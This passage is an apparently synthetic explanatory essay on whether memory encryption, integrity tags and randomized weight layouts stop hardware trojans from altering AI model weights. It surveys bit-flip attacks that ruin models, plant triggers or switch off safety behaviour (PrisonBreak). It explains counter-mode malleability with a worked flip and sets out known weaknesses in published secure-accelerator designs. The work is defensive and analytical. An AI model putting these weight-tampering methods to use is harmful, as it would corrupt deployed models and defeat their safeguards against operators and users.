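# Whether encrypted and layout-randomized accelerator memory defeats trojans that target model weights

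## How a memory trojan attacks model weights, and what encrypted memory is

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) that NVIDIA sells to data centres. How a neural network responds to an input depends on its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, which the accelerator fetches from memory whenever it runs the model. A memory trojan is a malicious circuit in the memory, the memory bus (the wires leading to the memory), or the memory controller (the unit that manages the traffic). It reads or alters the data passing through it. By altering the right weights, a trojan can ruin a model or plant a hidden behaviour in it without changing the model file or the software.

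A candidate defence encrypts the memory, attaches a check value to each piece of data, and stores the weights in a secret order. Encryption should turn a change that the trojan's designer chose carefully into random corruption, the check value should expose that corruption, and the secret order should hide which data to change. How well this works depends on where the trojan is located and what it must get right for the attack to succeed.

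### Why the weights sit outside the compute die

The compute die, the silicon that holds the arithmetic units, has some fast memory, but on most designs it is far too small to hold a modern model. *Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators*, by Zhao, Hu and colleagues, gives 100 to 300 kilobytes as typical for the accelerators they studied. Data-centre GPUs have tens of megabytes or somewhat more. A language model with 8 billion weights of one byte each needs 8 gigabytes. Most of the weights are therefore in DRAM (dynamic random-access memory, which stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor) most of the time. The DRAM is on separate silicon, and the compute die reads the weights from it in pieces.

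Manufacturers attach this DRAM in one of two ways. Graphics memory (GDDR) comes as separate chips on the circuit board around the GPU. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) closely examines the A6000, a workstation GPU with twelve of these chips, totaling 48 gigabytes. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes as stacks of DRAM dies inside the same package as the GPU, as in the H100, which has 80 gigabytes according to NVIDIA. An attacker can get at wires on a board much more easily than wires inside a sealed package.

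The memory controller sits between the arithmetic units and the DRAM. When a core requests a weight that isn't in the on-chip caches, the controller works out which memory chip and row hold it, sends a command that opens the row (copying its one or two kilobytes into a buffer), reads the part it needs, and closes the row before opening another in the same bank. It also issues regular refresh commands because the charge in the DRAM's capacitors leaks away. All DRAM traffic goes through the controller, so it handles the type, address and value of every request, as Zhao and colleagues point out. A dense language model uses practically all its weights at each step of text generation, so a circuit on this path receives the same data repeatedly.

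### Trigger, payload and location

A hardware trojan consists of a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, what it does once activated. The trigger mainly keeps the trojan inactive during testing, since a chip that misbehaved from the start would not ship. *FINN-Tro* (2026) uses about the simplest possible trigger, a counter. Its trojan sits in a compute unit of a neural-network accelerator, counts inferences (single runs of the model), and on every Nth run activates a payload that raises, lowers, or swaps the model's output scores.

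Triggers can be very small. *TrappeD* (Nagarajan, De and colleagues, 2020) simulated one built around a capacitor that gains a little charge each time the processor accesses one preselected address. It fires after about 1,800 accesses and takes up roughly 0.00005% of the area of a typical memory chip. The payloads act on the DRAM, for example by connecting two rows at the wrong moment so that the contents of one overwrite the other. Such payloads can corrupt data, leak it or make the memory unusable, but nothing in the circuit distinguishes a weight from any other stored bit.

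What a payload can accomplish depends a good deal on where the trojan sits.

| Location | What it can read | What it can change | What it handles if memory is encrypted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory chip or module | The bits stored in that chip, and the commands and addresses that reach it | Stored bits, refresh, and the data returned on a read | Encrypted data |
| Interposer (a small device inserted between processor and memory) | The signals on the wires it sits across | Data in transit, and the address a request goes to | Encrypted data |
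| Memory controller | Type, address and value of every request on its channel | Any value on its way in or out | Encrypted or readable data, depending on which side of the controller the encryption unit is |
| Compute die | Weights in use, intermediate results, outputs | Any of these | Readable data |

Interposers are the entry in this table that researchers have built and used against commercial machines. In 2025 a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built one for less than 50 euros and used it to bypass the memory protection on Intel and AMD servers, in an attack called Battering RAM. At the flip of a switch, the device redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. The researchers say this allows "corruption or replay of encrypted memory" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Another team built TEE.fail, a device costing under $1,000 that can inspect all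 the memory traffic inside a server with DDR5, the current generation of plug-in server memory, according to The Hacker News (2025).

Both devices work on ordinary server processors. An HBM package has no slot for such a board, and NVIDIA relies on that. In a blog post on confidential computing with GPUs, Chugh explains that the company leaves HBM unencrypted because on-package memory "is considered secure against everyday physical attack tools". That is reasonable for a technician with a soldering iron, but it doesn't cover a trojan inserted at the factory. NVIDIA does encrypt the traffic between GPU and memory on the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, whose memory chips are outside the GPU package. Some current accelerators therefore have encrypted memory, while others, including some that data centres use for large models, do not.

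The rows of the table can also change. TrendForce (2025) reports that a custom version of HBM4E, a coming generation of the memory, will have the memory controller in the base die at the bottom of the memory stack instead of in the host chip, its usual place until now. A trojan in the controller would then be a risk in the memory's supply chain. A GPU designer who distrusted that supply chain would have to encrypt data before it left the compute die.

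### How few bits it takes

A trojan on the memory path doesn't need to alter everything to do damage, though in principle it could. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) looked for the smallest set of bits they could flip to wreck an image classifier. They chose quantized networks because these are harder to damage. Quantization saves memory by rounding each weight to a small integer. An 8-bit weight is stored as an integer from −128 to 127, which is multiplied by a scale shared across the layer, so a single flip can change the integer by at most 128, for example from 3 to −125. In the 16-bit floating-point format, by contrast, flipping the top bit of the exponent multiplies a small weight by 65,536, turning 0.02 into about 1,311.

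Their search chooses one bit at a time. For each layer, it computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to every bit, which estimates how much the error would rise if that bit changed. It flips the bit with the largest estimated rise, measures the error and restores the bit. After trying every layer, it permanently flips the bit that raised the error most, then repeats the process. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, got 69.76% of images right on ImageNet, a test with 1,000 categories, and 69.50% with 8-bit weights. After 13 flips (the median of five trials) among 93,516,096 weight bits, its accuracy fell to about 0.1%, the same as guessing. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

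Much of the argument about encryption depends on that gap. If the damage comes from choosing specific bits, a defence that stops the attacker from choosing them prevents most of the damage, at least for a network like this one. The search for those bits requires the exact weights, their gradients and a sample of inputs (256 images here), but not the training data.

An attacker may prefer a model that still appears to work. In *TBT* (Targeted Bit Trojan), Rakin, He and Fan (2019) flipped 84 of the 88 million bits in a ResNet-18 that sorts images into ten classes. The altered network kept most of its accuracy on ordinary images, but when the researchers added a small precomputed patch, it put 92% of the test images in the class they had chosen. This attack also assumes complete knowledge of the model.

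Both results concern the effect of bit flips, not how to produce them. Lin and colleagues flipped bits on a real GPU by exploiting Rowhammer, a flaw in DRAM. Across five image classifiers with 16-bit weights, flipping the top exponent bit of one weight reduced accuracy by 56% to 80%. One flip was enough, compared with thirteen in the 2019 experiment, mainly because of the number format.

Language models are no more robust, despite their size. *SilentStriker* (2025) and *BitFlipScope* (2025) both describe an attack called GenBFA that flips 3 bits in an 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, falls from about 67% to 0%. Guessing would score 25%, so a score of 0% means the model no longer produces usable answers, and gibberish is easy to notice. *SBFA* (2025) reduces several language models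 to near-zero accuracy by flipping one bit.

Other attacks leave the model able to generate text. PrisonBreak, also described in *SilentStriker*, switches off a model's safety behaviour with 5 to 25 bit flips. According to *TFL* (2026), the SilentStriker attack makes the model give wrong answers in fluent prose. *BitHydra* (2025) uses 1 to 4 flips to make models generate text up to the length limit on more than 90% of prompts, which wastes the operator's computing time. Bits chosen on one model can also work against another. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) selected bits on language models, then flipped the same bits in vision-language models built on them. Accuracy fell by at least half in the configurations tested, without a new search.

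Two papers from 2026 show that random flips, not only chosen ones, can ruin a model. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) note that quantized models keep a few small arrays, such as biases and normalization weights, at higher precision. A random flip in one of these arrays lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while a random flip in the 8-bit weights did not lower it. Their attack assumes that flips can be placed inside those arrays, but it requires no knowledge of the weights. It reduced six image and audio networks and four language models to guessing in 81.5% to 100% of runs, with a median of at most 24 flips. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) scattered random flips over the 8-bit weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, and found that the model collapsed in 26 of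 500 trials, while most trials did little damage. Random corruption is therefore safe only on average, and its effect depends on where it lands.

### What the trojan has to get right

Suppose a model has 8 billion weights of 8 bits each, or 64 billion bits in total, and someone has found 13 bits that ruin it when flipped. The figure of 13 comes from ResNet-18. GenBFA needed only 3 on a model of this size, so 13 does not overstate what an attacker can do. If the accelerator reads its memory in pieces of 64 bytes, a typical size according to Zhao and colleagues, one pass through the weights takes 125 million read requests, and at most 13 of them contain any of those bits.

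To flip these bits, a trojan has to do four things. It has to recognise the model, because an accelerator may run many and flipping the same 13 positions in a different model would probably do nothing. It has to find the 13 weights at whatever addresses the software has assigned them this time. It has to store the change to make, which is only a bit position for a flip but a new value for a substitution. And it has to change the data as it goes past, without noticeably slowing the memory.

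The trojan needs little storage for its targets. Identifying one bit among 64 billion takes a 36-bit number, so a list of all 13 target bits fits in under 60 bytes. But nobody can write the list when the chip is made. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2024) observe in *Evil from Within* that the trained model usually doesn't exist yet when the accelerator goes into production, and that the company making the accelerator is often not the one making the model. The hardware also handles a model in excerpts, with no record of which layer or network an excerpt belongs to, so the trojan's circuitry has to work out which values to replace while staying small enough to escape inspection.

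Published designs deal with this in different ways. Joseph Clements and Yingjie Lao, in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), assumed a chip with the trained network already built in, so that the attacker in the supply chain knows every weight. That assumption suits a special-purpose device but not a general GPU. Warnecke and colleagues put their trojan in the compute hardware and made it programmable after delivery, but this requires access to the device a second time. Zhao and colleagues put theirs in the memory controller, where it corrupts intermediate results instead of weights. Setting those results to zero requires no knowledge of the model.

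An attacker might be able to compile a list of target bits before the chip is manufactured and still use it afterwards. If the vision-language result generalises, bits worked out on a popular open-weight model can also damage models derived from it. This would only help if developers keep building on the same model for as long as a chip takes to reach the data centre. An attacker following Abumandour and colleagues could instead target arrays by their size and number format, which change less from model to model than the weights do. None of these published trojans targets arrays this way.

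### How a trojan differs from Rowhammer

Most of the bit-flip research above assumes that the attacker uses Rowhammer rather than a trojan. In a Rowhammer attack, an ordinary program opens and closes the same rows of DRAM many thousands of times in quick succession. The electrical disturbance drains charge from cells in neighbouring rows, and if a cell loses enough charge before its next refresh, its bit flips. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the hardware, but does have to get a program running on the machine that holds the victim's model.

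Rowhammer's weak point is that it can flip only a few of the bits in memory. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 0.05% for the share of DRAM cells that are vulnerable. The vulnerable positions differ from chip to chip, even between chips of the same type, and hammering tends to flip other cells along with the intended one. Lin and colleagues hammered four banks of the A6000's memory and got eight flips to work with. *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) restricted its search to bits that the particular memory could flip, then moved pages of the model onto the vulnerable locations. It reduced 12 network designs to guessing with 2 to 24 flips each. Extra flips beyond the chosen ones made the damage smaller.

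Error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to repair small errors, gives some further protection. Lin and colleagues had it switched off, and so did *GPUBreach* (2026), which uses bit flips to corrupt the tables that control which program can access which part of GPU memory. *GPUThor* (2026) attacks GPUs that have error correction switched on.

Unlike a Rowhammer attacker, a trojan can alter any bit that passes through it, exactly and as often as required. If it sits on the bus or in the controller, it can also change the copy in transit and leave the stored one alone, so someone who later examines the memory finds nothing wrong. But a Rowhammer attacker can download the model, spend weeks on other computers searching for the bits to flip, and come back with a list made for that model on that machine. A trojan is fixed silicon with room for very little data, and its designer usually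 finished it before the model existed. The bit-flip experiments are therefore good evidence of how much harm a few changed bits do, but much weaker evidence that a trojan could find those bits.

### What encrypted memory is

Encryption uses a secret key to turn readable data, called plaintext, into ciphertext, which nobody can read without the key. In an accelerator with encrypted memory, a unit on the compute die encrypts all data going to DRAM and decrypts all data coming back, and the key stays on the die. The memory chips and the bus carry only ciphertext. They lie outside the trust boundary, which separates the parts the designers trust from the parts they assume to be hostile.

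Encryption alone hides data but does not detect changes to it. If a trojan alters some ciphertext, the unit on the die still decrypts it, and the accelerator computes with wrong weights. The encryption method determines how wrong the weights are and whether the attacker has any control over the error.

To detect changes, the accelerator needs an integrity tag, a short value that it computes from the data and a secret key and stores alongside the data. When it reads the data back, it recomputes the tag and compares the two. A mismatch shows that something has changed, and the accelerator can stop. A trojan without the key can't produce a matching tag for altered data, except by a very lucky guess.

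Even with tags, a trojan could save an old piece of ciphertext with its tag and return both later in place of newer data, because the old pair still passes the comparison. To prevent this, the accelerator can use a version number, a counter that goes up when it writes new data. The tag or the encryption depends on this number, so old data no longer verifies. This works only if the accelerator has a trustworthy record of the current number that the trojan can't reach. The resulting guarantee is called freshness, which means that a read returns the latest data written to that address. In the running example, encryption hides the values of the 13 bits, tags let the accelerator detect a flip in any of them, and freshness keeps a trojan from returning weights that the operator has since replaced.

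Experts disagree about whether protected memory stops the attack. Designers of secure accelerators say it does, and NVIDIA, in *Confidential AI Solutions*, tells customers that its technology preserves the confidentiality and integrity of models on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. Critics of encryption without integrity and freshness protection say encryption alone is not enough. They can cite Battering RAM, which Jesse De Meulemeester of KU Leuven sees as evidence of "a fundamental weakness in the way modern chips encrypt memory". Intel does not accept such attacks as failures of its product. In its notice on TEE.fail, it repeats that physical interposers are outside the scope of what it protects against, so the disagreement is partly about where the trust boundary should be. Researchers who study trojans inside the compute die think the answer depends on where the trojan is. In the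 attack by Warnecke and colleagues, the model stays intact everywhere outside the accelerator, so cryptographic checks on it detect nothing.

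## The case that encryption with integrity checks stops chosen weight changes

Secure accelerators keep the secret keys, the cipher engine (which encrypts and decrypts data) and the integrity-tag checker on the compute die, so a trojan in the memory or on the bus has access only to ciphertext.

In the strongest version of the argument, the trojan knows exactly which 13 bits ruin the model and can change any bit that passes through it. This knowledge doesn't help, because those positions are in the plaintext and the trojan can change only ciphertext. With a suitable cipher, no single ciphertext bit corresponds to the top bit of one weight, so a changed block decrypts to random values. The accelerator rejects the altered block because it no longer matches its tag, and the trojan can't produce a matching tag without the key. The trojan can therefore force the accelerator to stop, but can't choose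 what the model computes.

Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020) argue in *MgX*, which describes a memory protection scheme for accelerators, that their integrity check is as secure as the keyed hash function that produces its tags. Anyone who could get altered data past the check could use the same method to break the hash function, and knowledge of neural networks doesn't help with that. Cryptographers have been trying to break the standard keyed hash functions for decades.

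The argument combines two separate claims, that encryption randomises a change and that the integrity tag exposes it. Any sound tag does expose the change. Encryption randomises it in XTS mode but not in counter mode, which most academic accelerator designs use.

### One flipped bit in XTS mode

Most memory encryption uses the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which turns one 16-byte block into another using a secret key. Every output bit depends on every input bit. A large memory holds billions of these blocks, and the mode of operation is the rule for applying AES to all of them.

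XTS is a disk encryption mode that uses two keys, K1 and K2. *Interdiction in Practice* (Swierczynski, Fyrbiak and colleagues, 2019) gives its formulas for an encrypted USB drive. In them, P is the plaintext, C is the ciphertext, E and D are AES encryption and decryption, and ⊕ is XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ.

C = E_K1(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P = D_K1(C ⊕ T) ⊕ T

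The tweak, T, is a 16-byte value that depends on where the block is stored. On the drive, T = E_K2(i) ⊗ α^j, where i is the sector number and j is the block's position in that sector. Multiplying by α^j gives each position a different tweak. Memory encryption derives T from the memory address, so identical blocks of weights at different addresses have different ciphertexts.

Suppose, for example, that a 16-byte block holds sixteen 8-bit weights, and the attacker wants to change the fifth from 3 to −125 by flipping its top bit. The trojan flips the ciphertext bit in the same position. When the accelerator reads the block, the cipher engine XORs the ciphertext with T, so the input to D is wrong in exactly one bit. AES decryption spreads that difference across the whole block, and each of the 128 output bits changes with a probability of about one half. The final XOR with T doesn't undo this.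 Each of the sixteen weights becomes, in effect, a random draw from 256 possible values.

The fifth weight has a 1 in 256 chance of becoming −125, but the chance that it does so while its neighbours keep their values is about 1 in 2^128, so in practice this never happens. In 94% of cases all sixteen weights change. If the 13 bits of the running example are in 13 different blocks, the trojan has a 1 in 2^104 chance of giving all 13 weights their chosen values in one attempt, and it also scrambles the other 195 weights in those blocks.

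An attacker who will accept any value of at least 100 in magnitude, positive or negative, has a better chance of success, at 22%, because 57 of the 256 possible values qualify. XTS stops an attacker from choosing a weight's value, but this does not protect the model from damage.

Repeated attempts also help the attacker somewhat. Because XTS is deterministic, the same altered ciphertext at the same address decrypts to the same values until the key changes. After about 177 different alterations of one block, there is a one-half chance that at least one of them gave the chosen weight its chosen value, and the trojan could then repeat that alteration on every read. However, the attacker cannot tell from the ciphertext which alteration worked. They would need feedback from elsewhere, perhaps from an accomplice who queries the model and watches the answers, and the scrambled neighbouring weights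 would affect those answers too.

### The same flip in counter mode

In counter mode the data never passes through AES. The cipher engine uses AES to generate a keystream, a string of random-looking bits as long as the data, and XORs the two together. In Hua and colleagues' version, the input to AES is the block's address joined to its version number:

C = P ⊕ S, where S = E_K(address ‖ version)

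Decryption XORs the ciphertext with the same keystream, which cancels it. Now suppose the trojan XORs the ciphertext with a pattern Δ that has a 1 at every bit it is to flip. The accelerator decrypts the result as follows:

(C ⊕ Δ) ⊕ S = P ⊕ Δ

The flips come out exactly where the trojan put them, and no other bit changes. Here is the weight of 3 again, with an arbitrary keystream byte:

| Step | Bits | Value as a weight |
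| --- | --- | --- |
| Original weight | 00000011 | 3 |
| Keystream byte | 10110101 | |
| Ciphertext | 10110110 | |
| Ciphertext after the trojan flips the top bit | 00110110 | |
| Decrypted weight | 10000011 | −125 |

The trojan did not need the key, the keystream or the original weight to flip chosen bits. Cryptographers call this property malleability. A list of 13 bit positions therefore works on memory encrypted in counter mode just as it does on unencrypted memory, and it leaves the neighbouring weights intact.

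If the attacker also has the original weights, the trojan can replace them with any others. To change an original weight P into a chosen value P*, it XORs the ciphertext with P ⊕ P*. For example, it changes 3 into 100 by XORing the ciphertext with 01100111. The attacker can download P if the model is open-weight, but may not have it if the model is private. Without P, the attacker is limited to bit flips whose results depend on values the attacker can't read.

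Counter mode still makes the attack harder in one respect. A trojan could recognise a model in unencrypted memory by its weight values, but it cannot do this with ciphertext, so it has to locate its targets by address, order or timing.

Designers have good reasons to prefer counter mode. *SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which describes another secure accelerator, lists several, including that one AES circuit can both encrypt and decrypt, and that the accelerator can compute the keystream while the data is still on its way from memory. An XTS engine can't start decrypting until the ciphertext arrives. These advantages improve speed and chip area but don't make tampering harder, and in a counter-mode design only the integrity tag stops a chosen flip.

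At least one published design, *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020), can run without integrity tags. The user chooses at the start of a session whether to turn integrity protection on. Hua and colleagues consider encryption alone enough to keep data private, and their prototype, on a reconfigurable chip, has only encryption. This fits their aim, since a flipped weight doesn't reveal anyone's data, but a trojan on the prototype's memory bus could flip any weight bit it had located.

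Intel made the opposite choice for its recent server processors. *TNPU*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues, reports that the current version of SGX, Intel's technology for isolating sensitive programs, encrypts the whole memory in XTS mode but lacks the earlier version's hardware integrity protection. A bit flip in the encrypted memory produces random data on decryption, and there is no integrity tag to detect the change.

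### What an integrity tag adds

A tag has to do more than confirm that some block of data is genuine. It has to confirm that this is the right block for this address, in its latest version. Hua and colleagues therefore compute it over three things:

tag = H_K(C, address ‖ version)

H_K is a hash function with a secret key. It condenses its input into a short value that nobody can predict without the key. The input includes the ciphertext C, the block's address and its version number, so the tag is wrong if the trojan flips any bit of C, moves in a block from another address, or puts back an old block.

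The tags are usually stored in the same untrusted memory as the data, so the trojan can overwrite them, but this doesn't help it much. The correct tag for an altered block is one particular string of t bits, and a good keyed hash function gives the trojan no information about which string it is, even if the trojan has recorded the correct tags of millions of other blocks. A guess therefore succeeds with a probability of about 1 in 2^t, and the chance that at least one of q guesses succeeds is at most about q/2^t.

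Tags of 56 and 64 bits are common in this literature. Hua and colleagues use 64-bit tags and compare their design with a baseline with 56-bit tags, modelled on Intel's earlier memory encryption engine.

| Forgery attempts | Chance of at least one success, 56-bit tag | Chance of at least one success, 64-bit tag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 72 quadrillion | 1 in 18 quintillion |
| 1 million | 1 in 72 billion | 1 in 18 trillion |
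| 1 trillion | 1 in 72,000 | 1 in 18 million |
| 1 quadrillion | 1 in 72 | 1 in 18,000 |

Whether these odds are good enough depends on how many attempts the trojan gets. Suppose an accelerator reads 100 billion 64-byte blocks (6.4 terabytes) a second, and discards any block that fails its check but keeps running. A trojan that altered every block could expect its first success after about eight days against 56-bit tags, and after nearly six years against 64-bit tags. If the accelerator instead stops at the first failure and takes a minute to restart, the expected wait with 56-bit tags is about 137 billion years. Even with a million infected accelerators, the expected wait for the first success would be 137,000 years. Stopping at the first failure therefore adds more security than lengthening the tag by eight bits.

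The figure of 1 in 2^t assumes an ideal hash function. Some fast functions guarantee a little less for longer inputs, including GMAC, the tag function of a widely used encryption standard. Hua and colleagues use a GMAC unit to estimate their design's chip area. With GMAC, an attacker's best chance of forging a tag grows roughly in proportion to the number of 16-byte pieces the tag covers, so for a 64-bit tag over one kilobyte, the guarantee is nearer 1 in 2^58. That is still ample if the accelerator stops when a check fails, but a designer who shortens the tags and also enlarges the blocks weakens the guarantee in two ways.

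If an attacker guesses an integrity tag correctly, the effect depends on the encryption mode. In counter mode the accelerator accepts exactly the weights the attacker chose, while in XTS mode it accepts a block with at least sixteen random weights. An attack that needs 13 flips in 13 separately tagged blocks needs 13 correct guesses, but one would be enough against a model that a single flip can ruin.

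### How the published designs encrypt and tag data

TNPU, by Lee and colleagues, comes closest to the strongest form of the argument because it combines XTS with tags. Each 64-byte block has an 8-byte tag, which the accelerator computes from the block's contents, a 4-byte address and a 4-byte version number. If the tag doesn't match on a read, the accelerator aborts. A forger would have to guess a 64-bit tag, and even a correct guess would yield only random weights. However, a setting for each page of memory turns the tags on or off, so this protection covers only the pages where they are on.

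The other five designs compared here use counter mode. MgX uses one 8-byte tag per kilobyte, on the grounds that accelerators move weights several kilobytes at a time. GuardNN also fits the size of the tagged block to the accelerator, which writes 512 bytes at a time in the prototype. *Seculator* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2022) computes a much longer tag, 32 bytes for every 64-byte block, but doesn't store it with the block. It combines all the tags of a layer into a few running totals on the die. Shrivastava and Sarangi appear to have published the same design in 2023 as Securator, the name that later papers use.

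SeDA (Xuan and colleagues) also combines tags, as does *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), which develops the same ideas further. Both fit the size of the tagged blocks to the way a network's layers divide their data.

| Design | Encryption | Integrity tags | What the designers trust | What they assume is hostile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
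| MgX, Hua and colleagues | Counter mode | 8 bytes per kilobyte | The accelerator | Memory and host processor |
| TNPU, Lee and colleagues | XTS | 8 bytes per 64-byte block | The processor chip and the protected software on it | Operating system, memory and bus |
| GuardNN, Hua and colleagues | Counter mode | Optional, one per 512 bytes in the prototype's accelerator | The accelerator and its manufacturer | Memory and host processor |
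| Seculator, Shrivastava and Sarangi | Counter mode | 32 bytes per 64-byte block, combined by layer | The package with processor and accelerator | Operating system, memory and bus |
| SeDA, Xuan and colleagues | Counter mode | One per block of variable size, combined by layer or for the whole model | The accelerator | Memory and buses |
| Co-design of 2026, Xuan and colleagues | Counter mode | One per block of variable size, combined by tile, layer or model | The accelerator | Memory and buses |

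All six designs have nearly the same threat model, in which the accelerator chip is trusted and an attacker can read and change anything in memory. The attackers the designers describe are mostly malicious operating systems and people with probes, not chip factories. The model still covers a memory trojan, because it already allows for anything the trojan could do to the data. It doesn't cover a trojan in the accelerator, because the chip is assumed to be trustworthy. GuardNN makes this assumption explicit by requiring a trusted manufacturer to design and fabricate the chip.

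All six designs assume that memory is outside the chip or package, so applying them to high-bandwidth memory would require a trust boundary inside the package, between the compute die and the memory stack.

These papers support their security claims mainly by argument. Their experiments measure speed, memory traffic and chip area, mostly in simulation, and none tests the finished design against a memory trojan. This gap is small for the basic scheme, because AES and standard tag functions have had far more scrutiny than any accelerator paper could give them. The gap matters more where designers have altered the standard constructions to save hardware.

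SeDA's keystream is such a case. AES produces 16 bytes at a time, so a 64-byte block needs four separate pieces of keystream, and Shrivastava and Sarangi run four AES engines in parallel to make them. Xuan and colleagues want to use only one engine. They first show that reusing one 16-byte piece four times would be insecure. Zero is usually the most common value in a sparse network, so the most common value in the ciphertext is probably zero XORed with the keystream, which is the keystream itself. An attacker who finds it can decrypt the rest of the block.

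Their solution XORs the single AES output S with several round keys, the intermediate keys that AES derives from its main key. The four pieces become S ⊕ k1, S ⊕ k2 and so on, and they all differ. But if an attacker XORs two of the pieces together, S cancels and leaves k1 ⊕ k2. As long as the accelerator uses the same round keys for every block, that difference is the same throughout the memory. An attacker who knows the contents of one block, perhaps because part of the model is public, can work out the differences. After that, one recognisable 16-byte piece of any block reveals the other three. Xuan and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that the address and version number in S break any correlation between the pieces, but S cancels when the pieces are XORed. A variant in SeDA that mixes the address and version number into the round keys avoids this.

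The weakness doesn't let a trojan forge integrity tags, but it could reveal private weights, which an attacker needs to know to substitute chosen values in counter mode. The defense would then depend more on the tags.

### One tag for a whole layer

An 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes adds 12.5% to memory traffic, as Xuan and colleagues calculate, and this is why designers try to combine tags. The usual way is to XOR the tags of all n blocks in a layer into one:

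M = M1 ⊕ M2 ⊕ … ⊕ Mn

The accelerator can keep M on the die, where the trojan can't reach it. As the accelerator reads the layer, it computes each block's tag, XORs the tag into a running total, and compares the total with M at the end. If the trojan changes a bit in one block, that block's tag changes unpredictably and the total no longer matches M.

Combining the block tags with XOR leaves a weakness, because the result doesn't depend on their order. Suppose each block's tag covers only its ciphertext, so that M1 = H_K(C1) and M2 = H_K(C2), and the trojan returns C2 when the accelerator reads the first block and C1 when it reads the second. The accelerator then computes M2 ⊕ M1, which equals M1 ⊕ M2, so the check passes even though both blocks are in the wrong place. Xuan and colleagues call this a re-permutation attack.

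How much the attacker gains from a swap depends on whether the encryption keystream varies with the address. In an example from Xuan and colleagues (2026), the trojan swaps the second and sixth tiles of a layer (a tile is a piece that the accelerator processes at one time). Their design uses a keystream that depends on the address, so the accelerator would decrypt each swapped tile with the keystream for the other tile's address and get random-looking values. The trojan would corrupt two tiles without detection but would not choose the resulting values. Xuan and colleagues write that each tile still decrypts correctly and only the order is wrong, which would be true if the keystream didn't depend on the address. In that case, the trojan could rearrange real weights at will.

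The remedy is to include the position in each tag:

M1 = H_K(C1, address, version, layer, block number)

The swapped blocks produce H_K(C2, …, 1) and H_K(C1, …, 2), neither of which appears in the original sum. Both papers by Xuan and colleagues adopt this formula, and SeDA adds the number of the feature map (one of the arrays of intermediate results that a layer produces). Shrivastava and Sarangi had already included the layer, the feature map, the version number and the block's index in their tags in 2022. The swap therefore defeats XORed tags that cover only ciphertext, but not the formula Shrivastava and Sarangi published.

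Combined tags have another weakness when the accelerator reads the same data more than once. In Seculator, the running XOR for read-only data returns to zero after an even number of reads, because equal tags cancel in pairs. If a trojan changes a block in the same way on both of two reads, the two tags are wrong but equal, so they still cancel. For feature maps, Shrivastava and Sarangi detect such changes by keeping a separate total for the first read of each block and comparing it with what the previous layer wrote. They treat weights by analogy, but no previous layer writes the weights, so the accelerator needs a total from another trusted source, such as one it computes while loading the model. SeDA keeps such a total, a single on-die tag for all the model's weights, but the accelerator can't complete the comparison until the end of an inference.

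### The conditions under which the argument succeeds

Each step of the argument relies on something that a particular accelerator may or may not have. A memory trojan can't make a chosen change to a model's weights, except by a negligible stroke of luck, if all of these conditions hold:

- The trojan is on the ciphertext side of the cipher engine, and the keys never leave the trusted die.
- The cipher engine and the tag unit work as their designers intended.
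- The weights were correct when the accelerator first encrypted and tagged them.
- Tags cover everything that determines the model's behaviour, including the scales, biases and normalization weights that quantized models store separately.
- Each tag depends on the data, the address and a version number that the trojan can't influence. If the accelerator combines tags, each one also includes the block's position, and the total has a trusted value to match.
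- The tags are long enough for the number of attempts the trojan gets, which in practice means about 56 bits or more and an accelerator that stops when a check fails.
- The accelerator finishes the check before anyone relies on a result computed from the data.

XTS protects against chosen changes only if the cipher engine is intact. Swierczynski and colleagues altered the configuration of the encryption chip in a Kingston USB drive that had a US government security certification. They disabled the self-tests that would have caught the change and replaced the substitution tables in AES, which are the only nonlinear part of the cipher, with tables that return their input unchanged. The drive still worked and its ciphertext still looked random, but 32 known blocks of plaintext, one 512-byte sector, were enough to decrypt everything on it. The same alteration in an accelerator would also undo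 the protection against chosen changes, because flipping a ciphertext bit in a linear cipher changes the plaintext in a fixed pattern that anyone can calculate without the key.

Sound tags stop chosen changes in both XTS and counter mode, so the conditions don't include the encryption mode. The mode matters when the tags are missing or switched off. Without tags, XTS still prevents an attacker from choosing the new values, as long as the trojan only alters ciphertext and doesn't return older or misplaced blocks, but it lets random corruption through. Counter mode without tags lets an attacker flip chosen bits.

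## The case that a randomized layout hides the chosen weights

With counter-mode encryption and no integrity tags, a trojan can flip any weight bit whose address it has. A randomized layout is meant to hide those addresses by storing the weights in a secret order. The 13 bits of the running example are still in memory, but no longer at the addresses on the attacker's list. A trojan that follows the list flips bits in 13 unrelated weights instead, and a few arbitrary flips seldom do much damage to an 8-bit model.

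A randomized layout hides the chosen weights only if the memory is also encrypted, which prevents a trojan from searching for them by value. In unencrypted memory, the trojan could ignore addresses and look for the first eight bytes of each target block. Eight bytes have 2^64 possible values, so if weights were spread evenly over their range, the chance that any of the other 500 million blocks began with the same eight bytes as a given target would be about 1 in 37 billion. Real weights cluster around zero, so matches would be more common, but comparing a few more bytes would distinguish the blocks. Eight-byte fingerprints of all 13 target blocks would take only 104 bytes of storage.

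### Secret permutations and scrambled addresses

The most direct method is to shuffle the blocks secretly when the operator loads a model. The accelerator picks a random order, writes each block to its new place, and uses that order to translate every later request.

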